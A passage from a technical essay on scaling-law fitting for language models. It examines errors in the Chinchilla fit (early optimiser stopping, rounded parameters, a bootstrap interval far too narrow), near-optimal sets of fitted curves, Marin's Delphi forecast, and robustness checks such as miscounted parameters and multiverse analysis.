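SciPy's routine also stops when every component of the slope falls below a second tolerance, 10⁻⁵ by default, and averaging the loss over runs makes this test easier to meet too. Each run's Huber loss has a slope of at most 0.001 with respect to the log of its predicted loss. If the size term makes up 15 per cent of a typical loss, the average slope with respect to ln A is at most 0.00015. This slope falls below the tolerance once the contributions from runs above and below the curve cancel to within about 7 per cent of that maximum.

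Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original authors, confirmed in 2024 that the optimiser had stopped early. The replicators then reproduced the mistake by fitting their reconstructed runs with the averaged loss and default tolerances, and recovered the published parameters. This supports both the diagnosis and the quality of the reconstruction. The published values of A and B, 406.4 and 410.7, are oddly close. The starting grid used the same values for both coefficients, so the similarity may be a result of stopping early, but it could equally be a coincidence.

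The combination of SciPy's default settings and an averaged loss is still in use. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe the defaults as common practice in 2026, and their own fitting loss is an average. This may explain some of the distance they found between ordinary searches and the true minimum. Kricheli and colleagues saw a more extreme version of the symptom in fits that used squared errors and unlogged coefficients. In 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan's formula, the optimiser left both scale coefficients within one part in a million of a starting value and moved only the other parameters. For another formula, this happened in 510 of 900 fits.

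### What rounding did

D is so large that the third decimal place of β matters. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term B/D^β from 0.581 to 0.651 at 10 billion tokens, and from 0.302 to 0.342 at 100 billion. Rounding β alone therefore adds 0.04 to 0.07 to the predicted loss over this range, several times the error from reading losses off the colour scale. Rounding α and E offsets only a little of this increase.

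The first version of the replication compared the refit with the printed formula. The printed formula's residuals averaged −0.05, and 98 per cent of the refit's Huber losses were smaller than the printed formula's median loss. After obtaining more digits of the parameters, Besiroglu and colleagues revised the paper and attributed most of the poor fit to rounding. The unrounded parameters still fit significantly worse than the refit, and early stopping accounts for the rest of the gap.

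Dividing each variable by its geometric mean over the runs before fitting, as *Practical Scaling Laws* does, avoids the rounding problem. The exponents and E stay the same, but each coefficient becomes the size of its term for a typical run. If a typical run used 100 billion tokens, the data term in the original law would be 0.302·(D/10¹¹)^(−β). Rounding β to 0.28 would then leave the term unchanged at 100 billion tokens and raise it by only about 1 per cent at a trillion. Rescaling also helps the optimiser, because the data determine the size of a term for a typical run much better than its value at one parameter or one token.

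### From parameters to tokens per parameter

Putting each set of parameters into the formula for the compute-optimal size, N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), shows how the errors change the recommended model. The budget C is 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was meant to make better use of the same budget.

The refit gives 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. In the refit, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9. Their ratio is 0.2198, which becomes 0.120 when raised to the power 1/0.7136. C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², which becomes about 6.04 × 10¹¹ when raised to the power 0.5126. Multiplying these two results gives the number of parameters, and dividing C/6 by that number gives the number of tokens.

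| Parameters used | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter | The same ratio at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 153 |
| Original, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 93 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 16 |

Rounding accounts for the difference between 93 and 59, and the unfinished search accounts for most or all of the difference between 59 and 18. Besiroglu and colleagues state that the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, but they do not give the compute budget for that figure, which matters because the ratio rises with compute under the original exponents. The ratio reaches 70 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (seven times Gopher's budget) with the unrounded values and at about 3 × 10²² FLOP with the printed values.

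These differences would have had a smaller practical effect than their size suggests. If the refit is right, a developer who followed the printed formula at Gopher's budget would end up with a loss only about 0.007 too high. Making up for that would take about 26 per cent more compute, or 13 per cent with the unrounded values. That much extra compute is expensive in a large training run, but the increase is far smaller than the fivefold error in the ratio.

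Other uses of the formula are more sensitive to errors in the parameters. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the printed parameters put the data term at 0.163, while the refit puts it at 0.075. An analyst using the printed formula would expect more than twice as much improvement from unlimited extra data as one using the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues list several works that relied on the original parameters, including studies of how to trade training cost against the cost of serving users, an estimate of the carbon emissions from lowering the loss, and a popular essay arguing that developers might run out of text. Epoch's own researchers had used the original parameters to estimate an upper bound on the compute needed for AI that could replace human researchers.

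### An interval fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues reported a value of 0.46 for the exponent a from this method, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. This is an 80 per cent interval, because they refitted the law to 100 samples, each containing 80 per cent of the data, and took the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results.

When Besiroglu and colleagues ran their own bootstrap, the standard error of *a* was 0.018. An 80 per cent interval extends about 1.28 standard errors to each side, so its width should be about 0.046. They rounded this to 0.05, which is 50 times the reported width of 0.001. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. That means 600,000 runs instead of 240. The unrounded width still gives about half a million, whereas the original team had trained somewhat more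 than 400 models.

One possible explanation is that the team also used losses recorded during training, not just the final ones. A few hundred losses per run could have brought the total into the hundreds of thousands. Besiroglu and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the original paper specifies final losses and warns that losses from partway through a learning-rate schedule are too high. Losses from the same run are also strongly correlated, so they would not narrow a valid interval as much as losses from new runs would.

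The sampling scheme cannot explain why the intervals are so narrow either. If each sample took 80 per cent of the runs without repeats, the samples overlapped heavily, but that would only make the intervals about half as wide as those from an ordinary bootstrap.

Early stopping can account for the rest. If every bootstrap refit starts from the same place and stops after a few small steps, the estimates hardly move, whatever the data. The width of the resulting interval then reflects the stopping rule and almost none of the uncertainty in a.

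Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, reproduced this behaviour with a separate extraction. They used a different Chinchilla plot, which shows final loss against model size at fixed compute budgets. Because loss is on an axis, they did not have to infer it from colour. Their program recovered 115 runs by reading the numbers directly from the PDF, typically to three or four significant figures.

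Sun and Xiao refitted the additive law independently to each resample and got an interval for *a* that was about 0.045 wide and centred near 0.50. This agrees closely with the earlier replication and rules out imprecise colours as an explanation for the wide interval. The two results are not fully independent, since both datasets come from the same experiments. When Sun and Xiao instead started each refit from the parameters fitted to the full data, a common way to save time, they reproduced the narrow interval.

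Starting each bootstrap search from the full-data fit should do no harm if the search runs to its minimum and the resample has no better minimum elsewhere. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the starting grid in their bootstrap, but they used BFGS, a close relative of L-BFGS that came very near the minimum without the grid. The narrow interval therefore probably arises only when the search both starts from the full-data fit and stops too early.

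Later studies have taken more care, which requires more computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) refits every resample from its full grid of starting points, and *Practical Scaling Laws* uses eight random starts per resample for most formulas. But some of the first study's intervals are too narrow for a different reason. It fits a basic law first, then holds those parameters fixed while bootstrapping an extra term for repeated data, so the intervals for the extra term leave out any uncertainty in the basic law.

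### What the correction left standing

After the refit, the third Chinchilla method agrees with the other two, which never depended on the faulty search. Its 80 per cent interval for a runs from about 0.49 to 0.54, compared with 0.488 to 0.502 from the lower envelope of the training curves and 0.462 to 0.534 from the parabolas. All three methods now support growing model size and training data at about the same rate.

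The Chinchilla model also tested the advice directly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for Gopher's budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, with the lower figure coming from the faulty fit. They chose 70 billion, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. That is very close to the refit's optimum of 72 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which is four times as large, on nearly every evaluation. This shows that Gopher was too big for its training data, but one comparison between two large models is not enough to tell whether the best size is 70 billion or 50 billion.

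The refit is still imprecise for much larger models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOP and above. The original interval was too narrow to show this uncertainty.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

Several of the problems were visible in the published numbers. The original paper reports that the direct fit gives 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget, but the printed formula gives 32 billion, so readers could have found the rounding error by redoing the calculation. The exponents for model size and data, a and b, must add up to 1, but their reported intervals, 0.454 to 0.455 and 0.542 to 0.543, allow a sum of at most 0.998. The estimate of a, 0.46, also lies outside its interval, as does the more precise value, 0.456.

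The three methods also disagreed by far more than the reported uncertainty. The interval around 0.455 was only 0.001 wide, which excludes the other two methods' estimates of 0.49 and 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the lower value to the curvature of the frontier and the greater weight their fit gave to high-compute runs. That explanation was reasonable, but a gap of dozens of standard errors between methods applied to largely the same runs was also a reason to recheck the code.

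To test for early stopping, an analyst can multiply the fitting loss by 1,000 and run the search again. The best parameters cannot depend on this factor, so any noticeable change in them means that the first search had not finished. Tightening both tolerances tests for the same problem. The analyst can also compare the final coefficients with their starting values, as Kricheli and colleagues did, and try a different type of optimiser. Videau and colleagues got equally good fits from L-BFGS and from CMA-ES, which samples many candidate solutions and needs no slopes, but L-BFGS needed careful tuning to do this reliably. They also warn that early stopping becomes more likely when the program estimates slopes from small differences in the fitting loss, and recommend computing the slopes exactly by automatic differentiation.

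The simplest check on a bootstrap interval is to refit a few resamples from widely separated starting points. If the fitted values depend on the starting point, the interval is not usable. A stronger test is to simulate losses from a known law with realistic noise, run the entire procedure on many simulated datasets, and count how often the 80 per cent interval contains the true exponent.

Outsiders can run these checks only if they know what the original team did. *(Mis)Fitting* found that many scaling-law papers do not state which optimiser or fitting loss they used. The Chinchilla paper stated both but left out the stopping tolerances and the averaging that caused the error. If the team had published the fitting code and a table of N, D and final loss for each run, outsiders could have found the mistake in an afternoon.

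## Finding the other curves that fit almost as well

An optimiser returns the parameters with the lowest fitting loss it found, but not how well other values fit. A very different set of values may have a fitting loss only 0.1 per cent higher. Measured losses are noisy, so a gap that small is no reason to prefer one curve to the other, and retraining the same models with new random seeds could change which curve fits better. The two curves nearly coincide over the range of the measured runs but can diverge beyond it.

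Several curves can fit the same data almost equally well, even with well-designed training runs and complete optimisation, because a lower floor can compensate for a smaller exponent. This is more likely when the training runs leave parameters undetermined, and stopping the optimisation early adds a separate error.

Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore propose reporting the predictions of every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one. Write θ for a full set of fitted parameters and F(θ) for its fitting loss. The near-optimal set for a tolerance ε contains every θ with

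F(θ) ≤ F_min + ε

where F_min is the lowest possible fitting loss. Statisticians also call this the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The lowest and highest predictions within the set, for a model larger than any in the data, form a prediction range.

### Ruling out whole regions

An ordinary search calculates F only at the points it visits, so it cannot prove that no better point exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, an established method that eliminates whole regions of parameter values at once.

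Take a law in compute alone, L = E + A/C^α, and let C_min be the smallest budget among the runs. They replace the coefficient with K = A/C_min^α, which is the loss above the floor at that budget, and the exponent with r = e^(−α). The law becomes

L = E + K·r^s, where s = ln(C/C_min)

The value of s is never negative for the measured runs, so raising E, K or r can only raise the predictions. The same substitution works for each term of the additive law.

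A box is a range of values for each parameter. Its lowest predictions come from the corner where E and K are lowest and α is highest, and its highest predictions come from the opposite corner. Suppose E lies between 1.6 and 1.8, K between 1.0 and 1.2, and α between 0.1 and 0.2. For a run with 100 times the smallest budget, the lowest prediction is 1.6 + 1.0 × 100^(−0.2), or 2.00, and the highest is 1.8 + 1.2 × 100^(−0.1), or 2.56. If the run's measured loss was 2.7, every curve in the box is off by at least 5 per cent. If it was 2.3, some curve in the box might match it exactly, so the unavoidable error is zero.

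Putting these unavoidable errors into the Huber loss and averaging over the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. The bound is cautious, because the curve that comes closest to one run may be far from another, but it tightens as the boxes shrink. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains all the parameter values worth considering.
2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut it in half along its longest side.
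3. Calculate the fitting loss at the lowest and highest corners of each half, and keep the best fit found so far.
4. Discard any half whose lower bound is no better than that fit.
5. Repeat until the smallest remaining lower bound is within the chosen tolerance of the best fit.

No parameter values inside the starting box can then improve on the best fit by more than the tolerance.

To find the top of a prediction range, the search instead takes boxes in order of their highest prediction at the target scale, starting with the largest. It discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit, and stops when the next box lies entirely within a slightly enlarged near-optimal set. The search for the bottom works the same way, but orders boxes by their lowest prediction, starting with the smallest. In a three-parameter example, each search took less than a minute. The worst-case computation grows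 exponentially with the number of fitted parameters.

### How far the curves separate

Mlodozeniec and Frei built an artificial example in which the ambiguity is severe. They generated ten losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP from a curve that falls as C^(−0.47) up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and as C^(−0.33) after that. They then added 2 per cent noise and fitted the three-parameter law. Two of the fits had fitting losses within 0.12 per cent of each other, and both were within 1 per cent of the minimum fitting loss. One of these curves reaches at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP the same loss that the other reaches at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 74.6 times as much compute and 300 times the largest budget in the data. Across all fits within 1 per cent of the minimum, the predicted loss at 3 × 10²³ FLOP ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

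They also examined four real sets of language-model runs: the Chinchilla runs, Meta's Llama 3 runs, Apple researchers' runs on an open text collection called DCLM, and the Delphi series from Marin, a community project that trains language models in public. For each set, they fitted the five-parameter additive law in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. Among the curves that fitted at least as well, they then searched for the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest run's training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. Across the four sets, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two curves by a factor of 14 to 146.

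Part of that gap arose because the standard fits had stopped 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum fitting loss, rather than from ambiguity in the data. Using a fit 180 per cent above the minimum as the cutoff admits every curve with up to 2.8 times the lowest possible fitting loss, including many that a complete search would exclude. Searching from more starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 runs a search from 32 points found a better fit than the search from 3,125.

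The ranges could also be too narrow. Guaranteeing the ranges for the five-parameter law at such small tolerances would have taken too much computation, so Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search, which can miss the most extreme curves. The real data therefore show that the standard procedure leaves a wide choice of curves, but a complete search might find that the choice is even wider.

### Why a small difference in loss is a large ratio of compute

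Above the floor E, the best achievable loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent γ = αβ/(α+β). Getting from a loss L₁ down to a lower loss L₂ therefore multiplies the compute by

C₂/C₁ = [(L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E)]^(1/γ)

In the Chinchilla refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss floor E is 1.817 and the compute exponent γ is 0.178, so 1/γ is about 5.6. At Gopher's budget the best loss is 1.974, only 0.157 above the floor. Lowering the total loss by 1 per cent removes an eighth of that 0.157 and takes 2.1 times the compute, while lowering it by 3 per cent removes 38 per cent and takes 14 times the compute. A 146-fold ratio in compute corresponds to a drop of just under 5 per cent in total loss.

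For a developer who has fixed the budget and wants to predict the final loss, the error is a few per cent. The ratio matters for estimating how much compute a given loss requires, for example to forecast when developers will be able to afford that much compute.

### What tolerance the noise justifies

A near-optimal range describes which curves come close to one particular set of measurements. It is not a confidence interval, because a tolerance such as 1 per cent of the fitting loss has no probability attached.

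The tolerance can be set from the profile likelihood. Suppose the formula is right, and the errors in log loss are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². With n runs and p fitted parameters, the sum of squared residuals at the best fit is about (n − p)σ². The 95 per cent threshold for a single prediction is a rise of 3.84σ² above that minimum, so the tolerance is about 3.84/(n − p) as a share of the minimum.

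| Runs | n | p | Training compute, FLOP | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | 10 | 3 | 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 55% |
| Delphi | 81 | 5 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.1% |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 5 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 5 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² | 3.0% |
| Apple, DCLM | 149 | 5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² | 2.7% |

These figures are for squared residuals. The usual Huber loss treats most residuals almost as absolute errors, and if the noise has the heavier tails that suit such a loss, the tolerance is roughly half as large. In both cases, a tolerance of 1 per cent is much stricter than the noise justifies for ten runs. A few per cent is reasonable for the real sets, so a standard fit 2 per cent above the minimum is about as good as the best one. A fit 180 per cent above the minimum is much worse than noise can explain.

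A team that has repeated some runs with different seeds can estimate σ directly and use 3.84σ² as the tolerance. This is safer than estimating σ from the residuals, which also contain any error in the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei ignore seed noise and take each loss as given, although new seeds would change the losses and therefore the near-optimal set.

Even a well-chosen tolerance doesn't help if the formula is wrong. In the artificial example, the true curve has no floor and gives a loss of about 0.045 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Every fit within 1 per cent of the minimum predicts at least 0.120, so the guaranteed range excludes the true value. This happens because the three-parameter law can fit the slower decline after the bend only as the approach to a floor. The large residuals are a sign that the formula is wrong, since the best fit misses the ten points by about 6 per cent on average, whereas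 2 per cent noise alone would produce about 1.6 per cent.

Real runs show the same kind of error on a smaller scale. Videau and colleagues held out the 112 runs of the Farseer grid that used the most compute and predicted them from runs that used less. Their coupled formula had an average error of 0.60 per cent, and the additive law's was 3.9 times as large. No range calculated within the additive law alone accounts for that difference.

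### A forecast that held at 300 times the compute

Delphi produced a very accurate long extrapolation, even though the number of curves that fit suggests such extrapolations should often fail. Will Held and the Marin community fitted a scaling law to small models and registered a forecast before training the largest. Marin's *About Delphi*, the description published with that model, reports that the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens using about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 300 times the largest compute budget in the fit. On the Chinchilla curve above, an error of 0.2 per cent in loss corresponds to about 15 per cent in compute.

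Mlodozeniec and Frei's comparison includes Delphi's 81 small runs. They extrapolate from those runs to a model trained with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, which is almost the model Marin trained at 25 tokens per parameter. Marin's forecast was nearly exact. Yet for nearly the same extrapolation, some additive laws differed at least 14-fold in compute, even though they matched the small runs as well as the standard fit did.

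Marin's forecast missed the final losses of the seven larger Delphi models by 0.018 on average. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) fitted the additive law to the 81 runs, and its predictions missed by 0.149. Li and Liu then used TabPFN, a general-purpose prediction model for tables of data, to correct the additive law's errors. This cut the average miss to 0.009, so the small runs contained enough information for a better prediction. But they made the correction after the results were known, and the corrected prediction for the largest model was still off by 0.032.

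The difference probably arises because Delphi's forecast has to fit fewer combinations of model size and data. Its recipe assigns each compute budget one model configuration, so the forecast follows a single path through those combinations. An additive law has to fit the whole grid, including runs far from that path. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes one such run, which trained a model on about one token per parameter. Videau and colleagues found a similar contrast among their high-compute held-out runs. For those near the best ratio of data to size, a separate power law for each ratio missed by 0.77 per cent and the additive law by 3.47 per cent. But a developer cannot use a law for a single ratio to decide how to divide a budget between size and data.

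The design also removed several sources of error that had distorted the results of earlier studies. All the Delphi models share one architecture, one data mixture and one rule for adjusting the learning rate as training gets longer. Registering the forecast beforehand prevented anyone from choosing the formula after seeing the result.

A long extrapolation has also succeeded in particle physics, where *Predict before you train* predicted the losses of five models, trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in its fit, to within 0.7 per cent. But Delphi's test at 300 times the compute is a single observation. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds at each smaller Delphi budget but only one at 10²³ FLOP, so the effect of the seed at that scale is unknown. The error of only 0.2 per cent there may be partly luck. For a loss between 2 and 3, it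 is about 0.005, well below the average miss of 0.018 across all seven models. If both figures refer to the same measure of loss, the forecasts for the six smaller models were worse on average, although they extrapolated only about 3 to 30 times.

A sloppy model can predict well while its parameters remain uncertain, so an accurate forecast does not show that the fitted parameters are correct. Delphi's forecast also covers only compute-optimal training, and Marin notes that a smaller model trained for longer may be the better choice if many people will use it. Accurate forecasts of loss do not guarantee accurate forecasts of test scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard curve to the scores of Delphi models up to 10²² FLOP on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The curve's prediction for the largest model, which scored 25.9 per cent, was 12 percentage points too low.

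How far a fit can extrapolate depends on the runs that used the most compute. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* refits a law to Delphi models that received further training on other data mixtures. The law's predictions for 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP get worse when the fit leaves out runs above 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and they break down when it leaves out more runs.

Marin's next large forecast, for a model with 535 billion parameters (about 23 billion active per token), has been less accurate so far. Marin fitted L = 1.5 + A/C^α to four smaller runs, with a separate fit for each stage of training. Fixing the floor E at 1.5 instead of estimating it from the data rules out most of the competing curves by assumption. Li and Liu compared the forecast with 14 measurements from the first 15 per cent of training and found an average miss of 0.058, or about 2.5 per cent of the loss.

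## Testing which conclusions survive changed inputs

A near-optimal set shows how far predictions can vary while the runs, the counting rules and the formula stay fixed. An analyst can also change one of these inputs, refit the curve and see whether the conclusion changes. This test should track the conclusion, such as the best number of tokens per parameter, because the fitted parameters can change a lot without affecting it.

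The best model size grows with compute C as C to the power β/(α+β), so raising both exponents by 20 per cent leaves that power unchanged. When Czech and colleagues changed the fitting loss on the Chinchilla runs, β likewise moved much more than that power did. Other conclusions are less stable than the parameters behind them. For example, whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with compute depends on which exponent is larger. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the two differ by only about one standard error, so a small change in either could reverse the trend.

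### Three counts of the same models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, tests how much Chinchilla's advice depends on the recorded model sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues had published the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. Schaeffer's team recalculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, which adds up the parameters in the embedding and in each layer's four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices. The formula gave a lower count than the published one for every model, by 3.6 to 15.2 per cent and by 7.4 per cent on average. One model has 1,266 million parameters in the published table and 1,073 million by the formula. With five attention matrices per layer instead of four, the formula matched 44 of the 50 published counts, and the largest gap fell to 8.7 per cent.

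The team then refitted the additive law with each of the three sets of counts, reusing the code from the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues. None of the five fitted parameters changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell slightly as compute grew, by 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase with the published counts and by 0.6 with those from the standard formula.

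### Four deliberate distortions

To find how large an error would change the advice, Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the parameter counts from the standard formula in four ways and refitted the law each time.

| Recorded size | Range tried | Effect on the fit | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| c × N | c from 0.001 to 1,000 | A changes as c^α | Shifts by a factor of about 1/c, with a flat trend |
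| N + c | c from −40 million to 40 million | α goes from 0.199 to 0.481, E from 1.565 to 1.897 | Falls with compute if c is negative, rises if c is positive |
| μ(N/μ)^s, where μ is the geometric mean size | s from 0.32 to 3.2 | α changes as 1/s | Rises with compute if s is below 1, falls if s is above 1 |
| N × a random factor | Spread from 1 per cent upwards | Wider intervals, lower α and A | Higher, with intervals about ten times as wide |

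Suppose an analyst records cN instead of N. The fit can still match every loss if the new coefficient A′ satisfies

A′·(cN)^(−α) = A·N^(−α), which gives A′ = A·c^α

Multiplying every parameter count by a constant c changes only A in the fit and leaves the exponent the same. With α = 0.35, doubling every count raises A by 27 per cent. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), so the change in A reduces it by a factor of c, and 20 tokens per parameter becomes 10. (A figure caption in the paper gives the shift as c^α, but the paper's derivation gives about 1/c.) The practical advice is unchanged, because each real parameter is now counted as two and 10 tokens per recorded parameter is still 20 tokens per real one.

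This explains why the three sets of counts agreed so well. The standard formula gives counts roughly 0.926 times the published ones. Using them changes A by less than 3 per cent, well within its standard error of about 26 per cent, and raises the ratio only from 20 to about 21.6.

Adding a constant does more damage because it changes small models by a larger proportion than big ones. When N grows by 1 per cent, N + c grows by only N/(N + c) per cent. The size term must still fall by α per cent to match the data, so the fitted exponent has to be

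α′ = α·(1 + c/N)

No single exponent satisfies this for every N. With c = 40 million, α′ is 1.95α for the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, but only 1.04α for a model with a billion. The fitted exponent is therefore a compromise. Its values at the two extremes, 0.199 and 0.481, are close to what this formula gives for a model with 100 million parameters, so the smaller models had most of the influence on the fit. To keep the curve near the data, A must also rise more than a hundredfold between the extremes. The paper reports a rise of about 2.5 times, which probably means 2.5 powers of ten.

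The parameter exponent α changed while the data exponent β hardly did, so the gap between them changed too. With β at 0.366, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters halves with each tenfold increase in compute if α is 0.199, and rises by 37 per cent if α is 0.481. Leaving out embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues did, is similar to subtracting a constant from the parameter counts, and it also makes the best model size appear to grow too fast. However, the largest changes tested are much bigger than any likely mistake in the Chinchilla counts, since subtracting 40 million leaves the smallest model with only about 2 million parameters.

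Even a modest error can tilt the trend if it grows with model size. At s = 1.1, the analyst overstates the size of a model ten times the mean by 26 per cent and understates the size of one a tenth of the mean by 21 per cent. If α and β were equal before this error was introduced, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters falls by about 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, or 28 per cent over a thousandfold increase.

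Random errors in the recorded model size N widen the intervals and also bias the fitted α downward, because they weaken the relationship between recorded size and loss. When the typical error was a factor of about 24, the data barely constrained A and α.

### How far the verdict reaches

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their results support this for the counting errors that the published table might contain, which all go in the same direction and are mostly similar in size. The support is weaker for errors that differ between small and large models, because two of the four distortions changed the trend with compute, which developers need to extrapolate.

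The test also varied only the parameter counts, keeping the same reconstructed runs, additive formula and fitting method in every refit. Changing other inputs has had much larger effects. Restoring the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded cuts the best ratio to about a third of its value, and the extra parameter in the formula of Videau and colleagues cut it roughly tenfold or more on another set of runs. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore robust to plausible miscounting of parameters, but this test provides no evidence that it would survive a different choice of runs or formula.

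### Refits with eight choices varied

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer varied many more inputs: the formula, the learning rate, the range of runs, the counting rules, the use of checkpoints, the starting points, the fitting loss and the optimiser. They used their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs, and the runs of Porian and colleagues. All eight inputs affected the result, but by very different amounts.

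The range of runs included in the fit had one of the clearest effects on the estimated best ratio of training tokens to parameters. A law fitted only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10²² FLOP, and one fitted only to runs with at least 22 put it above 22. An analyst who trained models only on one side of 20 would therefore have found support for staying on that side. Dropping all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the recommended ratio substantially. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports the same sensitivity to the range of data in nearly all of its fits, and notes that confidence intervals should in principle account for it.

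The learning rate mattered about as much. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer's results varied dramatically depending on whether they fitted models trained at the best of several learning rates or models that all shared one rate. Fits with a fixed rate were more stable, possibly because the best rate for each model lay between the values they tried, which added noise. They recommend a fixed rate, or one that follows a set formula as models grow. The formula looks safer, because a single rate can suit large models better than small ones, and Porian and colleagues had to tune their settings by model size to remove the last part of Kaplan's error.

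The effect of the formula depended on the data. Forcing α and β to be equal gave a law close to Chinchilla's on all three sets of runs, but letting them differ did so only on the runs from Porian and colleagues. Kaplan's formula failed, nearly always implying that the best amount of training data was a single token.

The fitted law depended too much on where the search started. On the Chinchilla runs, a search that began at the published parameters barely moved, although a search from all 4,500 starting points found a better fit. On the team's own models, the full search gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's. The team attributes this sensitivity to local minima, which is plausible, but a search that barely moves could also have stopped too early, as the original Chinchilla search did. In either case, part of the variation comes from failed optimisation, which a better search would remove.

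The remaining choices had smaller or less regular effects. Leaving embeddings out of the compute count or using C = 6ND instead of a detailed count made little difference. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count N changed the law substantially for the runs of Porian and colleagues, and more so at larger scales. Changing the fitting loss affected the result less than most other choices did, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Most optimisers gave similar results, and the exceptions followed no obvious pattern. Adding checkpoints from the middle of training sometimes made the fits more stable.

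These comparisons show how much a result can change, but not which version is right. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer judged their fits mainly by comparing them with earlier published laws rather than by testing how well they predicted larger models. Chinchilla's published parameters are a poor standard for such comparisons because the optimizer used to fit them stopped too early.

### What published studies leave out

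Readers can try alternative choices only if a paper describes the original ones. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a formula. Twenty-three of the 51 did not describe how they fitted the curve, and 15 did not fully define their variables, such as how they counted parameters or compute. Only 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 shared the measured scores or the trained models. Most did not check their law in any meaningful way, such as by predicting the performance of larger models. Among papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, most used fewer than 50.

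Their proposed checklist covers the formula, the training runs, the measurements and the fitting procedure, including the optimiser's settings and any runs left out. For a reader who wants to refit the law, the most useful item is probably a table of N, D and loss for every run, because with it they can vary most of the other choices in minutes. The learning rate is an exception because testing a different one requires retraining the models.

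### Reporting a full set of fits

An analyst can go further and publish the alternative analyses. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes listing all the reasonable and non-redundant ways to analyse the data, showing the results of all of them, and drawing statistical conclusions from the whole set. Psychologists developed a closely related method, multiverse analysis. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) distinguishes it from an ordinary sensitivity analysis, which usually checks whether one assumption biases the result.

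For a scaling law, an analyst might try every combination of two ways of counting N, three formulas, three rules for excluding runs and two fitting losses, which makes 36 fits. The analyst sorts the fits by the quantity being estimated, such as the best ratio at the planned budget, and plots them in that order with confidence intervals. Marks below each point show which options produced it, so readers can easily see if all the fits with high ratios share one formula.

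Only defensible options belong in the set of alternatives. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) distinguish truly arbitrary choices from those where one option is better justified. Whether to count embeddings in the size term is an open choice, because the evidence is mixed. Leaving the last layer out of the compute budget is a mistake, because the hardware performs those operations, and so is using an optimiser that stops early. Including such mistakes would make the conclusion look more uncertain than it is.

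The analyst also needs to know which choice matters most. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, measure this by comparing fits that differ in one choice only. If f(j, b) is the result with option j for the choice in question and combination b of all the others, then

importance = average over b of [spread of f(j, b) over j]

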